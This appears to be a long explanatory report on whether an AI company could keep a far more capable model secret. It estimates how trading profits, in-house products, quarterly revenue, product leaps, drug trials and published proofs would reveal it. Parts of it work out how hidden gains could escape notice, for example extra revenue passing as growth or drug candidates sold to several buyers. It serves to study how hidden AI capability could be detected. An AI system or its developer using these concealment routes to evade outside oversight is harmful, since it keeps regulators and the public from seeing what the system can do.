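The individual trades would have looked ordinary. Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the firm, reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its millions of trades. If the trades were independent and each won or lost the same amount, an observer would need about 40,000 of them to expect a z-score of 3. The expected score after 400 trades would be only 0.3.

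Medallion also shows how market depth limits the amount a fund can invest profitably. The fund has been closed to outside money since 1993 and pays out most of its profits, so it stayed at about $10 billion between 2010 and 2018. It returned more than 29% after fees in each of those years. If Renaissance could have reinvested everything at 63.3% a year, $10 billion would have become more than $1.3 trillion in a decade. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor at Duke University, told Whyte that funds with a good idea often take in more money and then become less profitable. The firm's two funds for outside investors, which use other strategies, made 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018, when Medallion made 76%.

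Outsiders have partial explanations for Medallion's returns. Harvey pointed to low trading costs, the refusal to grow, and staff who stay for years and take no secrets to rivals. Gregory Zuckerman, whose book on Simons made the full returns public, added cheap borrowing and better data. Cornell compared finding Medallion to seeing a *Tyrannosaurus rex* in the back garden, but a hedge fund consultant thought he had chosen the wrong baseline, and that Medallion was closer to a high-speed trading company than to an investment fund. None of them could name a fund that had done as well for as long.

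Medallion's unusual returns were public long before Zuckerman's book appeared in 2019. By 2000 the business press was reporting that the fund had returned 35.6% a year after fees since 1988, about twice the return of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. People in finance studied the fund closely and some tried to copy it, but they still do not know exactly how it works. An extreme result can evidently be public for decades without outsiders learning its cause.

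An AI company probably could not count on the same patience. People expect some trading firms, such as Renaissance, to be very good at trading. A company that sells chatbots normally makes almost no trading profits, so even a modest amount would need explaining, and a hidden AI would be one of the first explanations a journalist thought of. Harvey's point about staff also works against an AI company, because researchers move between the leading labs and would take what they knew with them.

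This extra suspicion arises only if somebody connects the trades to the company. If a hedge fund made the same profits with an AI company's secret model, its results would look like those of any other good hedge fund.

### How insiders trade when they fear getting caught

Better evidence comes from people who trade on a secret and expect someone to be looking for them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, investigates illegal insider trading, and its case files record what the traders knew, when they learned it and what they bought. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta (2018) collected these details by hand from 530 SEC investigations for *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*. Their sample covers more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies between 1995 and 2018.

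Between the tip and the public announcement, share prices moved by an average of 48.64% when the news was about a merger or acquisition and 17.64% when it was about earnings. Despite these large moves, the median trader placed only two trades, two weeks apart, and made $95,109. A few very large cases raised the average profit to about $1.27 million.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta added a regulator to Kyle's model, one that looks for unusual trading and imposes fines. Their version predicts that when the legal risk goes up, an insider will trade less, and will do more of the trading early instead of waiting until just before the news. To test this they needed changes in legal risk that the traders had not caused, and they found two:

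- In 2014 a US appeals court narrowed the law in a way that mainly helped people who had received tips through social connections. Those people then traded more heavily, by about 0.31 standard deviations in dollar volume.
- Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in New York, became known for pursuing insider trading aggressively. While Bharara was in office, a normalized measure of insiders' share of trading fell by 66.9% in that district.

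The average value of the tips that insiders in Bharara's district acted on also rose, by about 0.20 standard deviations, which suggests that they stopped using the less valuable ones. The evidence on timing is weaker. The effect was in the expected direction in both tests but was statistically significant only after the court ruling.

These files contain only people who got caught. Regulators who search for unusual trading tend to find the boldest traders, so Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that their results understate how much fear of the law restrains insiders in general. That seems right, but it doesn't help estimate how many insiders are never caught, which is the most important question for a secret AI. There could be as many of them as there are insiders in the files, or fifty times as many.

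*Becker Meets Kyle* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2019), an earlier version of the study, looked separately at cases that reached the SEC through its whistleblower reward scheme after the authorities' own monitoring had missed the trades. After a 2010 law made enforcement tougher, the traders in these cases reduced the size of their trades more sharply than the others did. They seem to have been more careful, but they were still exposed because someone reported them.

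The same version found that on the days when insiders traded, they accounted for nearly 10% of the trading in the shares and 30% of the trading in options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a fixed price. The people in the sample were often a large part of a small market, and their orders moved prices. But the larger study found that by the time they had finished trading, prices had moved by no more than 40% of the information's initial value, so most of what they knew was not reflected in prices until the announcement.

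A company that trades lawfully on an AI's forecasts would not risk a fine. It would still lose a great deal if rivals learned of the AI, so it would have reason to be just as cautious, trading less often and only on the more valuable forecasts. Whether an AI company would behave this way is a guess, because the study is about individuals who feared prosecution.

### Skill, inside information and a lab's own releases

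Forecasting well from public data is legal, whether a person or an AI does it. US law forbids traders from breaching a duty by trading on material nonpublic information, which means facts that would matter to investors and that the public doesn't have.

An AI can mix confidential information with public data without anyone intending it, because it may have access to both. According to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Skadden, a company may be at risk if its employees deploy or supervise a model that they know can use such information in breach of a duty. Deliberately avoiding that knowledge is no defence, and the regulator does not have to show that the model itself intended to deceive anyone.

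AI companies also know about their own upcoming releases, which is an unusual kind of inside information. In February 2026, IBM's shares fell sharply after Anthropic suggested that its AI could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many of IBM's customers still use. Anyone who had known about the announcement the day before could have profited from it without using AI.

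That would be very dangerous for an employee. Gesmer Updegrove, another law firm, describes the case of Matthew Panuwat, who worked at a small drug company and learned that Pfizer was about to buy it. Panuwat bought options in a different drug company, expecting its shares to rise on the news, and the investment doubled. The SEC won the case, although Panuwat had never traded shares of either company in the deal.

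The AI company's own legal position is less clear. Panuwat misused his employer's secret, but a company that traded in IBM's shares before its own announcement would be using its own secret, so it is harder to say whom it would be betraying. A breach of duty would be much easier to find if the company traded in its own shares, or on secrets that its customers had typed into its chatbot.

People already bet on AI releases through prediction markets, websites where users stake money on future events. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on one such site, Polymarket, bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. The Information reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th and that four of the accounts together made over $13,000. Outsiders noticed the bets despite the tiny sum, because they were public and concerned one company and one date. The outsiders suspected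 employees but had no names.

The companies can investigate further because they know who had access to what. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes a report in *Wired* that OpenAI dismissed someone after an internal investigation into activity on Polymarket and similar sites. In May 2026, according to Fortune (2026), prosecutors charged a Google engineer with making more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using the company's unpublished data on the year's most popular searches. The charges are allegations and concern search data, not an AI release.

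AI companies have begun to write rules about employee trading. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* notes that OpenAI bars its staff from prediction-market trades in which inside knowledge gives them an unfair advantage. In July 2026 Reuters relayed a report that Anthropic was considering making all employees sell their shares on schedules fixed in advance, a restriction that companies usually apply only to top executives and some finance and legal staff. Such rules limit how employees use the company's secrets but don't stop the company from trading for itself.

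Very accurate forecasting could also attract investigators, even if it is lawful. Gesmer Updegrove points out that a model can reach conclusions that are economically equivalent to inside knowledge without access to any. If an AI worked out from public data that two companies were about to merge, and its owner bought shares in one of them a week before the announcement, the trade would look like insider dealing. An investigator might well ask how the owner knew, and a company that has done nothing illegal can still have to reveal the AI to a regulator to clear itself.

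### How well AI models trade so far

The AI models that outsiders have been able to test in markets are mostly poor traders. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-size models from four companies through three periods of US stock-market history: the 2020 crash and recovery, the falling market of 2022, and the rise of 2026. Each model could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies and made a decision every fifth trading day, using only earlier prices and news.

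Wang then split each model's return into the part that came from holding certain kinds of shares and the remainder, called alpha, which might reflect skill in choosing them. In 91 runs, no alpha was statistically significant, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. The models' decisions did about as well as picking a random company from the same industry on the same day. The models tended to buy shares with good news, but two of them earned about as much when Wang tested them without headlines. A simple rule that follows price trends made more money than any model in two of the three periods.

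These tests also show how statistical noise can delay detection. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random settings ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. With a year of daily returns, the typical standard error of a model's alpha was about 7.2 points. At that level of noise, a model that truly beat the market by 7 points a year would need about four years to reach a z-score of 2 and nine to reach 3. An edge (an advantage in information or skill that lets a trader or firm earn more than competitors) can therefore make a lot of money well before anyone can prove it exists.

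Results with live prices are no better. ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes Alpha Arena, a series of contests in which eight leading AI systems each received $10,000 per contest to trade US technology shares for two weeks. Together they lost about a third of their money, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a much larger group, including 3,505 accounts in which an AI traded its user's cryptocurrency for 21 days. It reports no sign that the AIs could predict whether prices would rise or fall.

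Stronger models have done better in a test that gave them advance knowledge. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) showed four AIs old front pages of *The Wall Street Journal* and let them bet on US shares and government bonds as if they had seen each page a day early. Predicting the market is quite hard even with the next day's news. People trained in finance had only broken even when they played this game for real money, and about one in six had lost everything.

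| Player | Average final wealth, from $1 million | Bets on the right side | Average bet on shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, standard version | $2.59 million | 60.7% | 10.8 times wealth |
| Claude, strongest version tested | $3.34 million | 67.9% | 5.2 times wealth |
| ChatGPT, standard version | $1.47 million | 54.3% | 6.9 times wealth |
| ChatGPT, strongest version tested | $2.76 million | 62.6% | 6.1 times wealth |

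Five very successful professional traders averaged $2.3 million. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that Claude finished ahead of human players in 76% of about 200 sessions. But Elm Wealth thought all the standard versions bet far too much. A player that bets ten times its wealth loses everything if the market moves 10% against it.

These scores may overstate the AIs' skill, because the front pages came from 2008 to 2022 and the models could have read about what happened next. Elm Wealth told them not to use market data and monitored the reasoning of every model except Grok, but Wang's work suggests that these precautions might not be enough. The model GPT-5.6 Luna was given no data and asked how individual shares had moved in parts of 2022. Its ranking of the shares had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking, compared with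 0.25 for the period after its training data ended.

These results reveal little about a secret superhuman AI. Wang did not test the strongest models, and the strongest Claude in Elm Wealth's test, Opus 4.7, is already several releases old. Also, everyone can use a public model, so other traders will already have acted on any opportunities it can easily find. Elm Wealth quotes the columnist Matt Levine: "If ChatGPT knew what stocks would go up, it would be managing Renaissance." A model that could predict which stocks would rise would make most of its money while only its owner had it, and the owner would have no reason to enter it in a public contest.

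AI may help trading firms more as a researcher than as a trader. *New LLMs are proving to be surprisingly good quants* (Mannix, March 2026) reported that models' progress in mathematics had made it plausible for them to help with the research behind trading strategies. As more firms use AI this way, a secret model would face stronger competition. In a simulated market of AI traders, *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) found that wider adoption of advanced AI cut the benefit of upgrading to it by 44%. A secret model is therefore likely to be worth less in the markets if ordinary AI spreads through them sooner.

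### The size of the prize

One former quantitative trader estimated in 2026 that trading firms earn about $200 billion a year from trading, and that the most successful make as much as $50 billion each. The trader also thought that a leading AI company could set up its own trading desk in under a year and make $1 billion or more after all costs. These are one insider's rough figures, but they are good enough for a comparison.

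A profit of $1 billion would be 0.5% of the industry's revenue. Rivals would be very unlikely to notice the missing money, because their results vary so much anyway. It would also make little difference to a frontier AI company. At Anthropic's rate of sales in the second quarter of 2026, $1 billion is about 2% of a year's revenue. By one estimate, a gigawatt of AI computing costs $12–15 billion a year, so $1 billion would pay for about a month of it, and a leading company may well use more than a gigawatt.

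Even the Medallion fund's trading profits are small next to Anthropic's revenue. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* put those profits at $100 billion since 1988, or a little over $3 billion a year on average. Anthropic took in that much from customers in about four weeks in the second quarter of 2026.

To change the finances of a company this size, a trading desk might have to make about $20 billion a year. That would equal a tenth of the industry's revenue, although some of the money would come from ordinary investors instead of trading firms. Profits that large would be much harder to miss. Mollick's traders might then find that their strategies had stopped working, and they would look for the cause. They would probably suspect one another first, because good strategies also stop working when an ordinary competitor discovers them.

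Rumours circulated during 2026 that an AI company was already secretly using its own models to trade. They seem to come from a social-media post and from people who say they heard the same thing elsewhere, and nobody has produced trading records or a witness willing to be named. Many former traders work at the leading labs, so the companies could probably do it. For now, though, they have little need to depend on trading, because selling access to their models brings in far more than $1 billion a year.

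## Revenue, products and businesses run in-house

Selling access to a model probably brings in more money than using it to trade would, but also lets competitors use the model. A company could instead keep its best model to itself and use it to write software, design drugs or run whole businesses. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users*, recalled that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something similar in 2019. The plan was to build a superintelligence, ask it how to make money, and do what it suggested.

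### Why a company might keep its best model

The former quantitative trader who estimated trading firms' earnings also argued that AI companies will move in this direction, because an edge is worth more in total when only one firm has it. Suppose the price of bitcoin differs by 1% between two exchanges, and $100 million a year can be traded at that difference. If only one trader knows about it, that trader makes $1 million a year. If a second trader finds out, competition might shrink the difference to 0.5%, and the two would make $500,000 a year between them.

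Sharing an advantage also reduces profits in product markets, by an amount that depends on how the firms compete. In a textbook Cournot model, *n* identical firms each choose how much to sell, and the price falls linearly as total sales rise. Together they earn 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of what a single firm would.

| Firms with the edge | Combined profit | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
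| 2 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 | 56% | 11% |
| 10 | 33% | 3% |

One competitor does much less damage here than in the bitcoin example. But an AI company that sells access to its model has thousands of business customers. If many of them use the model to enter the same market, most of the benefit will go to the people who buy their products.

Selling could still be the better choice if the AI company could charge for the whole advantage. The trader doubted this, guessing that customers would pay only about 20% more for a better model because most of their work doesn't need it. List prices suggest that some will pay much more. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per unit of text as Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down. But most spending goes to cheaper models, and competition is pushing prices down. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s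 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

The trader also expected open models to catch up with the best private ones in 6 to 12 months, which would leave little time to charge a high price. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, a newsletter article from July 2026, argued that the best strategy depends on the size of the lead. It said that one or two companies far ahead should sell their models at a large markup, while companies that are roughly level should sell products built on their models. A company with a narrow lead, which the article attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic, might do best to hold back its newest model and use it to build products that competitors can't yet match.

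Bayesian Investor's *A Business Model for AI* (2025) predicted that AI companies would become more like startup incubators, which fund and advise new firms. They would own the startups and staff them with their best models. An ordinary incubator can't find enough talented founders, but an AI company could run more copies of its model. The company would also need less safety testing, since only trusted employees would have access to the model. The post's guess was that between 2028 and 2033 a leading AI company could create one to ten successful startups a year, each worth between $1 billion and $100 billion. Their combined value would be between $1 billion and $1 trillion a year, a range too wide to show whether the plan would pay for the data centres.

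### What keeping it would cost

The first cost is lost sales. In the Ramp spending data, Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of what US businesses paid for Anthropic's models. If the top model had the same share of all Anthropic's revenue, withdrawing it would have put about $1.9 billion of sales at risk in the third quarter of 2026. Some customers would have switched to a cheaper Claude model, and the computing power that served the others would have been free for in-house work. But some would have moved all their Anthropic spending to a rival.

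An AI company that competes with its customers can lose them even if it keeps selling the model. Sacra cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched its own legal product.

AI companies also lack experience in most industries. Shopping centre owners could run the shops themselves, but they usually rent the space to people who know the business. Software is the easiest industry for an AI company to enter, because its staff already know how to make and sell software. In other industries, a superhuman AI might make up for much of the missing knowledge, but its owner would still need factories, licences and hospitals willing to run trials.

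Investors want growth, and sales of a withheld model would stop well before new businesses could replace them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noted that prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by about 4% on news that its revenue had grown by "only" 45% in three months. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the low end of what the press expected, 4% is $60 billion. A secret business would have to be extremely profitable to make up for a few disappointing quarters.

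Altman now publicly rejects keeping the best AI in-house. In an interview that Big Technology quoted, he said, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentration of power with AI "a terrifying thing". The statement doesn't bind OpenAI, and by November staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to keep future models internal.

A company can also sell its second-best model and use the best one itself. This avoids most of the lost sales as long as the second-best model is still competitive. Anthropic already does something like this with Model 2.

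### What a company has to publish

Whether in-house businesses would expose a secret model depends partly on what the company must publish about its income. Private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish accounts. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on an unnamed person who knew what the company had told investors. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 also reached the public through a journalist, showing revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion.

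Before Anthropic listed its shares, it chose which figures to announce, and it preferred "run-rate revenue", an estimate of a year's revenue at the current pace. Willison (2026) collected the announced figures, which rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Willison also quoted a leaked description of the formula, which multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12, and adds the two. A single usage-based sale of $100 million in those 28 days would therefore add $1.3 billion to the announced figure.

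Anthropic confidentially sent the SEC a draft of its registration statement at the start of June. The regulator could then study the company's accounts, but the public had to wait until 26 October for Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An amendment a week later added third-quarter results. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the listing in November raised $81.3 billion.

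As a listed company, Anthropic has to publish much more.

| Item | What a listed US company must publish | What Anthropic's filings contained |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Total every quarter, split into broad types | $16.956 billion in the third quarter; over nine months, 79% from usage and 21% from subscriptions |
| Profit and costs | Every quarter, with an audit once a year | Third-quarter operating loss of $567 million; $9.9 billion spent on computing and infrastructure |
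| Headcount | Once a year | 5,300 employees |
| Large customers | Any that provide 10% or more of revenue | None that large; the top five provided about 25% |
| Acquisitions | Large ones within days, others in the accounts if they matter to investors | – |

These categories are broad enough to hide a successful product. If Anthropic used a secret model to write an accounting program and sold it by subscription, the income would probably be included in the $6.9 billion of subscription revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic would have to report separate figures for a business if managers ran it as a distinct segment and it reached 10% of the company's revenue, profit or assets. In the third quarter, 10% of Anthropic's revenue was $1.7 billion.

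Costs are no easier to trace. A secret model needs a lot of computing power, but Sacra points out that Anthropic's computing figure covers more than serving customers, so outsiders can't tell from it how much computing power the company used for its own projects. If the model saved money inside the company, the profit margin would rise but revenue wouldn't change.

The disclosure rules for acquisitions also depend on size. A listed company usually has to announce within four business days that it has bought assets worth more than 10% of its total assets, and the threshold for buying a whole business is generally higher. At the end of September, Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments alone, so 10% of its total assets was more than $13 billion. It has already bought Coefficient Bio, a company that might help it discover drugs.

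Low headcount would be weak evidence of a secret AI at Anthropic, although a company whose AI does most of the work needs few people. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to $3.2 million per employee, or $12.8 million at a yearly rate. That would be an anomaly in most industries, but the public already knows that Anthropic sells the work of its models, which could explain the figure.

Even a company's managers may not know where all its revenue comes from. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic estimates 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion over nine months.

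Listed companies must also describe the main risks to their business, and these descriptions can reveal more about a secret AI than the accounts do. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning in the amended filing that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

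Investors quickly notice when a figure is missing. Anthropic's October filing left out third-quarter results, and some people claimed that the company was hiding bad ones. Mowshowitz thought it more likely that the company had been unable to prepare the figures in 26 days.

### How much extra income could pass as growth

Anthropic's revenue has grown too unevenly to give outsiders a reliable baseline. According to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026), it rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. It then grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third.

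Forecasts have had large errors even over a few weeks. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), which compiled public information about the company's finances in early June, included a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue for the quarter ending that month. Actual revenue was $11.555 billion. That was growth of 144% from the first quarter, compared with the 130% implied by the projection, and the difference can be explained without a secret AI.

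Suppose outsiders' forecasts of next quarter's growth at Anthropic and OpenAI can be off by 10 percentage points without seeming odd. For comparison, consider a firm with Anthropic's revenue that grows by about 1% a quarter, where forecasts are usually within 1 point. Assume also that the extra income from the secret AI falls into existing revenue lines and that no insider talks about it.

| Company | Latest quarterly revenue | Assumed forecast error | Extra revenue that could pass as growth |
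|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion | 10 points | $1.7 billion |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 10 points | $1 billion |
| Slow-growing firm | $17 billion | 1 point | $170 million |

Anthropic could take in ten times as much extra income as the slow-growing firm without standing out. If the extra income then stayed at $1.7 billion a quarter, forecasters would include it in their baseline, and it would not look like further growth. It would total $6.8 billion a year, enough to run about half a gigawatt of AI computing.

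The contrast between the two firms is wider in profit than in revenue. If the extra $1.7 billion cost almost nothing to earn, it would raise Anthropic's margin by around 10 percentage points. But Anthropic's operating margin, adjusted to leave out share-based pay and charitable donations, rose from −13% to 19% between the first and second quarters and then fell to 15%. A 10-point change would fit easily within that range. If the slow-growing firm normally keeps 5% of its revenue as profit, or $850 million a quarter, an extra $170 million would raise its profit by 20%. Analysts would ask why, even though its revenue looked normal.

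OpenAI's figures are even harder to use as a baseline. *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays reports that revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter and that sales to businesses doubled. The company still made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so an extra $1 billion of profit would only have reduced the loss. Outsiders also can't simply compare the two companies, because Anthropic counts all sales of its models through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

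These amounts depend on rapid, uneven growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027, so it can keep its accounts private for now. Anthropic will publish results every quarter. If Anthropic's growth steadies and forecasts improve to within 2 points, the extra revenue that could pass unnoticed at its present size would fall from $1.7 billion to about $340 million a quarter.

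### When a product is suddenly much better

A sudden improvement in a company's products may not expose a secret AI, because large improvements are now common. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its puzzles, while leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

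The difference between those two scores shows that the software around a model can greatly affect its score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, also released in November, scored 79% on the standard setup. Since OpenAI and a competitor made similar leaps at almost the same time, ordinary progress is a good explanation for both.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has a model far beyond anything it has released. Suppose also that 80% of companies with such a model would announce a leap this large within a year, as would 60% of companies without one. Seeing the leap would then raise the observer's estimate only to 13%. A product that competitors still couldn't match after two years would be much stronger evidence, because competitors usually catch up in 6 to 12 months.

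The models a company releases may also be weaker than the ones it has internally, so public test scores only show the minimum its AI can do. It may sell a smaller version because it is cheaper to run, or restrict what a model can do for safety reasons. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only approved organizations can use Mythos. A test of Fable on a restricted subject might therefore measure the safeguards instead of the model's full ability. A company with a large lead could also release a series of models that each beat the competition by a little. Its public record would then look like steady progress, however strong its internal model was.

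Finished products reveal even less. Anyone with access to a model can give it new problems and see where it fails, but someone who buys an accounting program learns only how well that program does accounts. The program might not contain any AI, even if a secret model wrote it. So if a company stopped selling access to its models and sold products instead, outsiders would lose one of the best ways to measure its AI.

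### How soon gains would show in different industries

A company with a secret AI could make money quickly in some industries but would have to wait years in others. The times below are rough estimates.

| Industry | When gains could appear | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Weeks or months | The product itself, as soon as it goes on sale |
| Office services | Weeks or months | Faster work, but often not the savings |
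| Computer chips | One to three years | Speed and power use, once buyers can test a chip |
| Drugs | About ten years for approval | Registered trials, then regulators' decisions |

Software suits a company with a short lead because the company could launch several products before rivals caught up. Users would quickly notice if the products were unusually good, but they would be less likely to conclude that a secret AI had written them, since most software companies already use AI to write code. The number of products might attract more attention than their quality, especially if the company had few programmers.

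In office services, the benefits of AI may be hard to see from outside the company. Sacra mentions a report that PwC, a consultancy, used Claude to cut an insurance process from ten weeks to ten days. A customer might notice the faster service, but the lower labour costs would appear only within the company's total expenses. A new chip would take longer to appear but would be easier to measure. Anthropic's 15-person chip team already uses Claude for design work, although nobody has published how much time this saves.

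Drug development is slow and leaves unusually good public records. An AI might find a promising molecule in a day, but its owner would still have to test it on people. US law requires companies to register most drug trials beyond the first phase, generally within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Historically, about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. At that rate, a company that put ten drugs into trials would have only about a 1 in 600 chance of getting five or more approved by luck.

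The first signs would come earlier. About three in ten drugs get through the second phase of trials, which tests whether a drug seems to work. At that rate, the odds against a company's first six drugs all passing would be about 1,400 to 1. Outsiders might learn of such a run around five years after the first trial began. They would still have to rule out a very good research team, or one that had chosen unusually easy diseases to treat.

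The AI company could earn money much sooner by selling its candidate drugs to an established drug maker. The buyer would then run the trials under its own name, and a high success rate might look like the buyer's skill. If the AI company sold to several buyers, the successes would be spread among their records, and someone would have to trace each drug to its origin to see the pattern.

AI companies have so far achieved little in drug development. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching biological data and helped to identify an enzyme system, but researchers are still investigating what the system does. The company has not separately reported significant revenue from scientific research. A drug that entered human trials in 2027 would probably reach patients in the late 2030s. If rivals kept catching up within a year, they would have matched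 the model that designed the drug long before then.

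## Research results and patents

Published discoveries are more likely than most kinds of output to reveal a hidden capability, because some can be checked quickly. Mathematicians or a computer program can check a mathematical proof on the day it appears, whereas it may take ten years to find out how good a drug's designers were.

### Why a discovery can reveal more than a profit

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 is right. The encryption system RSA, which protects much of the internet, depends on the same imbalance with far larger numbers. One of them, RSA-2048, is a 617-digit number published as a challenge. Someone who announced its two factors would show that they could break at least one key of that size, without having to explain how.

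An investor needed about three years of the Medallion fund's results to rule out luck, but a single factorization of a 617-digit number would be enough, because nobody could do that by luck. Unusual results are also easier to recognize in mathematics than in profits, since mathematicians know which famous problems are open and roughly how far earlier attempts got.

However, a discovery puts only a lower limit on its finder's ability. It doesn't show how many other problems the finder tried, and it may not even show that the finder was a machine. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for seven years, mostly in secret, before announcing a proof in 1993. If a company published one short, brilliant proof under the name of a talented mathematician on its staff, most readers would credit the mathematician, but they would be much more suspicious of a hundred proofs in unrelated fields.

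A discovery can expose the AI only if the company publishes it or uses it in a way that leaves a trace. For example, someone who can break a cipher can read intercepted messages without changing them, so neither the sender nor the recipient sees anything unusual.

### What the results of 2026 revealed about unreleased models

AI companies published mathematics from unreleased models throughout 2026. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level problems. At the start of August, the company published solutions to ten more, each of which had gone at least a decade without progress on its main result. OpenAI said the solutions came from an internal version of Astra, its next major model, and had cost less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000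 on without success. Solving ten out of ten would have cost under $20,000 in total, whereas solving ten out of a thousand could have cost close to $2 million and would make the model look much less impressive.

Astra became available to the public about five weeks later. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported its release in early September, along with further results in geometry, coding theory and other fields.

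OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts for a much larger release. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) describes 722 manuscripts that the company put online on 6 October, all from a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. Each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking in OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro service, and nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent.

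Outsiders could infer from these figures that the model worked across many fields, cheaply and with little human guidance. They could not tell whether OpenAI had held back any results, and they learned little about how well the model would do at tasks such as running a company, where no computer can check the answer.

A panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI had asked AI companies a week earlier to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. It also asked them to stop testing hard problems on private models, because this could let the companies get ahead of everyone else in the field. According to an insider in Huxiu's *AI“奥本海默”时刻* (2026), the October release was in a sense a rehearsal for a future in which OpenAI publishes a model's results but keeps the model private.

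The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed among the whole numbers, was a much more important problem. The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that Alpöge released millions of lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Alpöge said the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. A person writing ten pages a day would need 68 years to write that much, so readers could have guessed that a machine was involved even if Alpöge had not told them.

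The proof shows that Anthropic had a model that could help produce an extraordinarily long, correct argument. It doesn't show what the work cost or how much of the thinking was done by Alpöge, who described the discovery as made "working with Claude". It is also unclear how long Anthropic had the proof before the public heard of it. In a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said, "I just could not live if I waited even longer." So there was some delay, and the decision to end it seems to have been partly personal.

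Ten days later Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that designers expect to withstand quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that an internal research version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new way for a quantum computer to attack two of the new encryption standards, while the other three support the security of lattice methods. The attack is far from practical. Even against the weakest versions of the standards, it would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is much larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

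The papers showed that the model could produce original research in a difficult part of cryptography. But outsiders could not tell from them whether it had also found practical attacks on other systems, because Anthropic would have had good reason not to publish those.

The Riemann proof, OpenAI's manuscripts and the lattice papers were all made public voluntarily, so they don't show whether a hidden result would have become known. A result that was successfully withheld wouldn't appear on a list like this.

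The lattice papers come closest to a test, because rumours about them began two weeks before publication. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* traced the rumours to vague social media posts by employees and to researchers who said they had seen the findings. Kanchwala writes in *'Not An Anthropic Group'* that 21 cryptographers set up a review group before any result was public. Anthropic then gave this group and the US government early access to the work, so more people could have leaked it.

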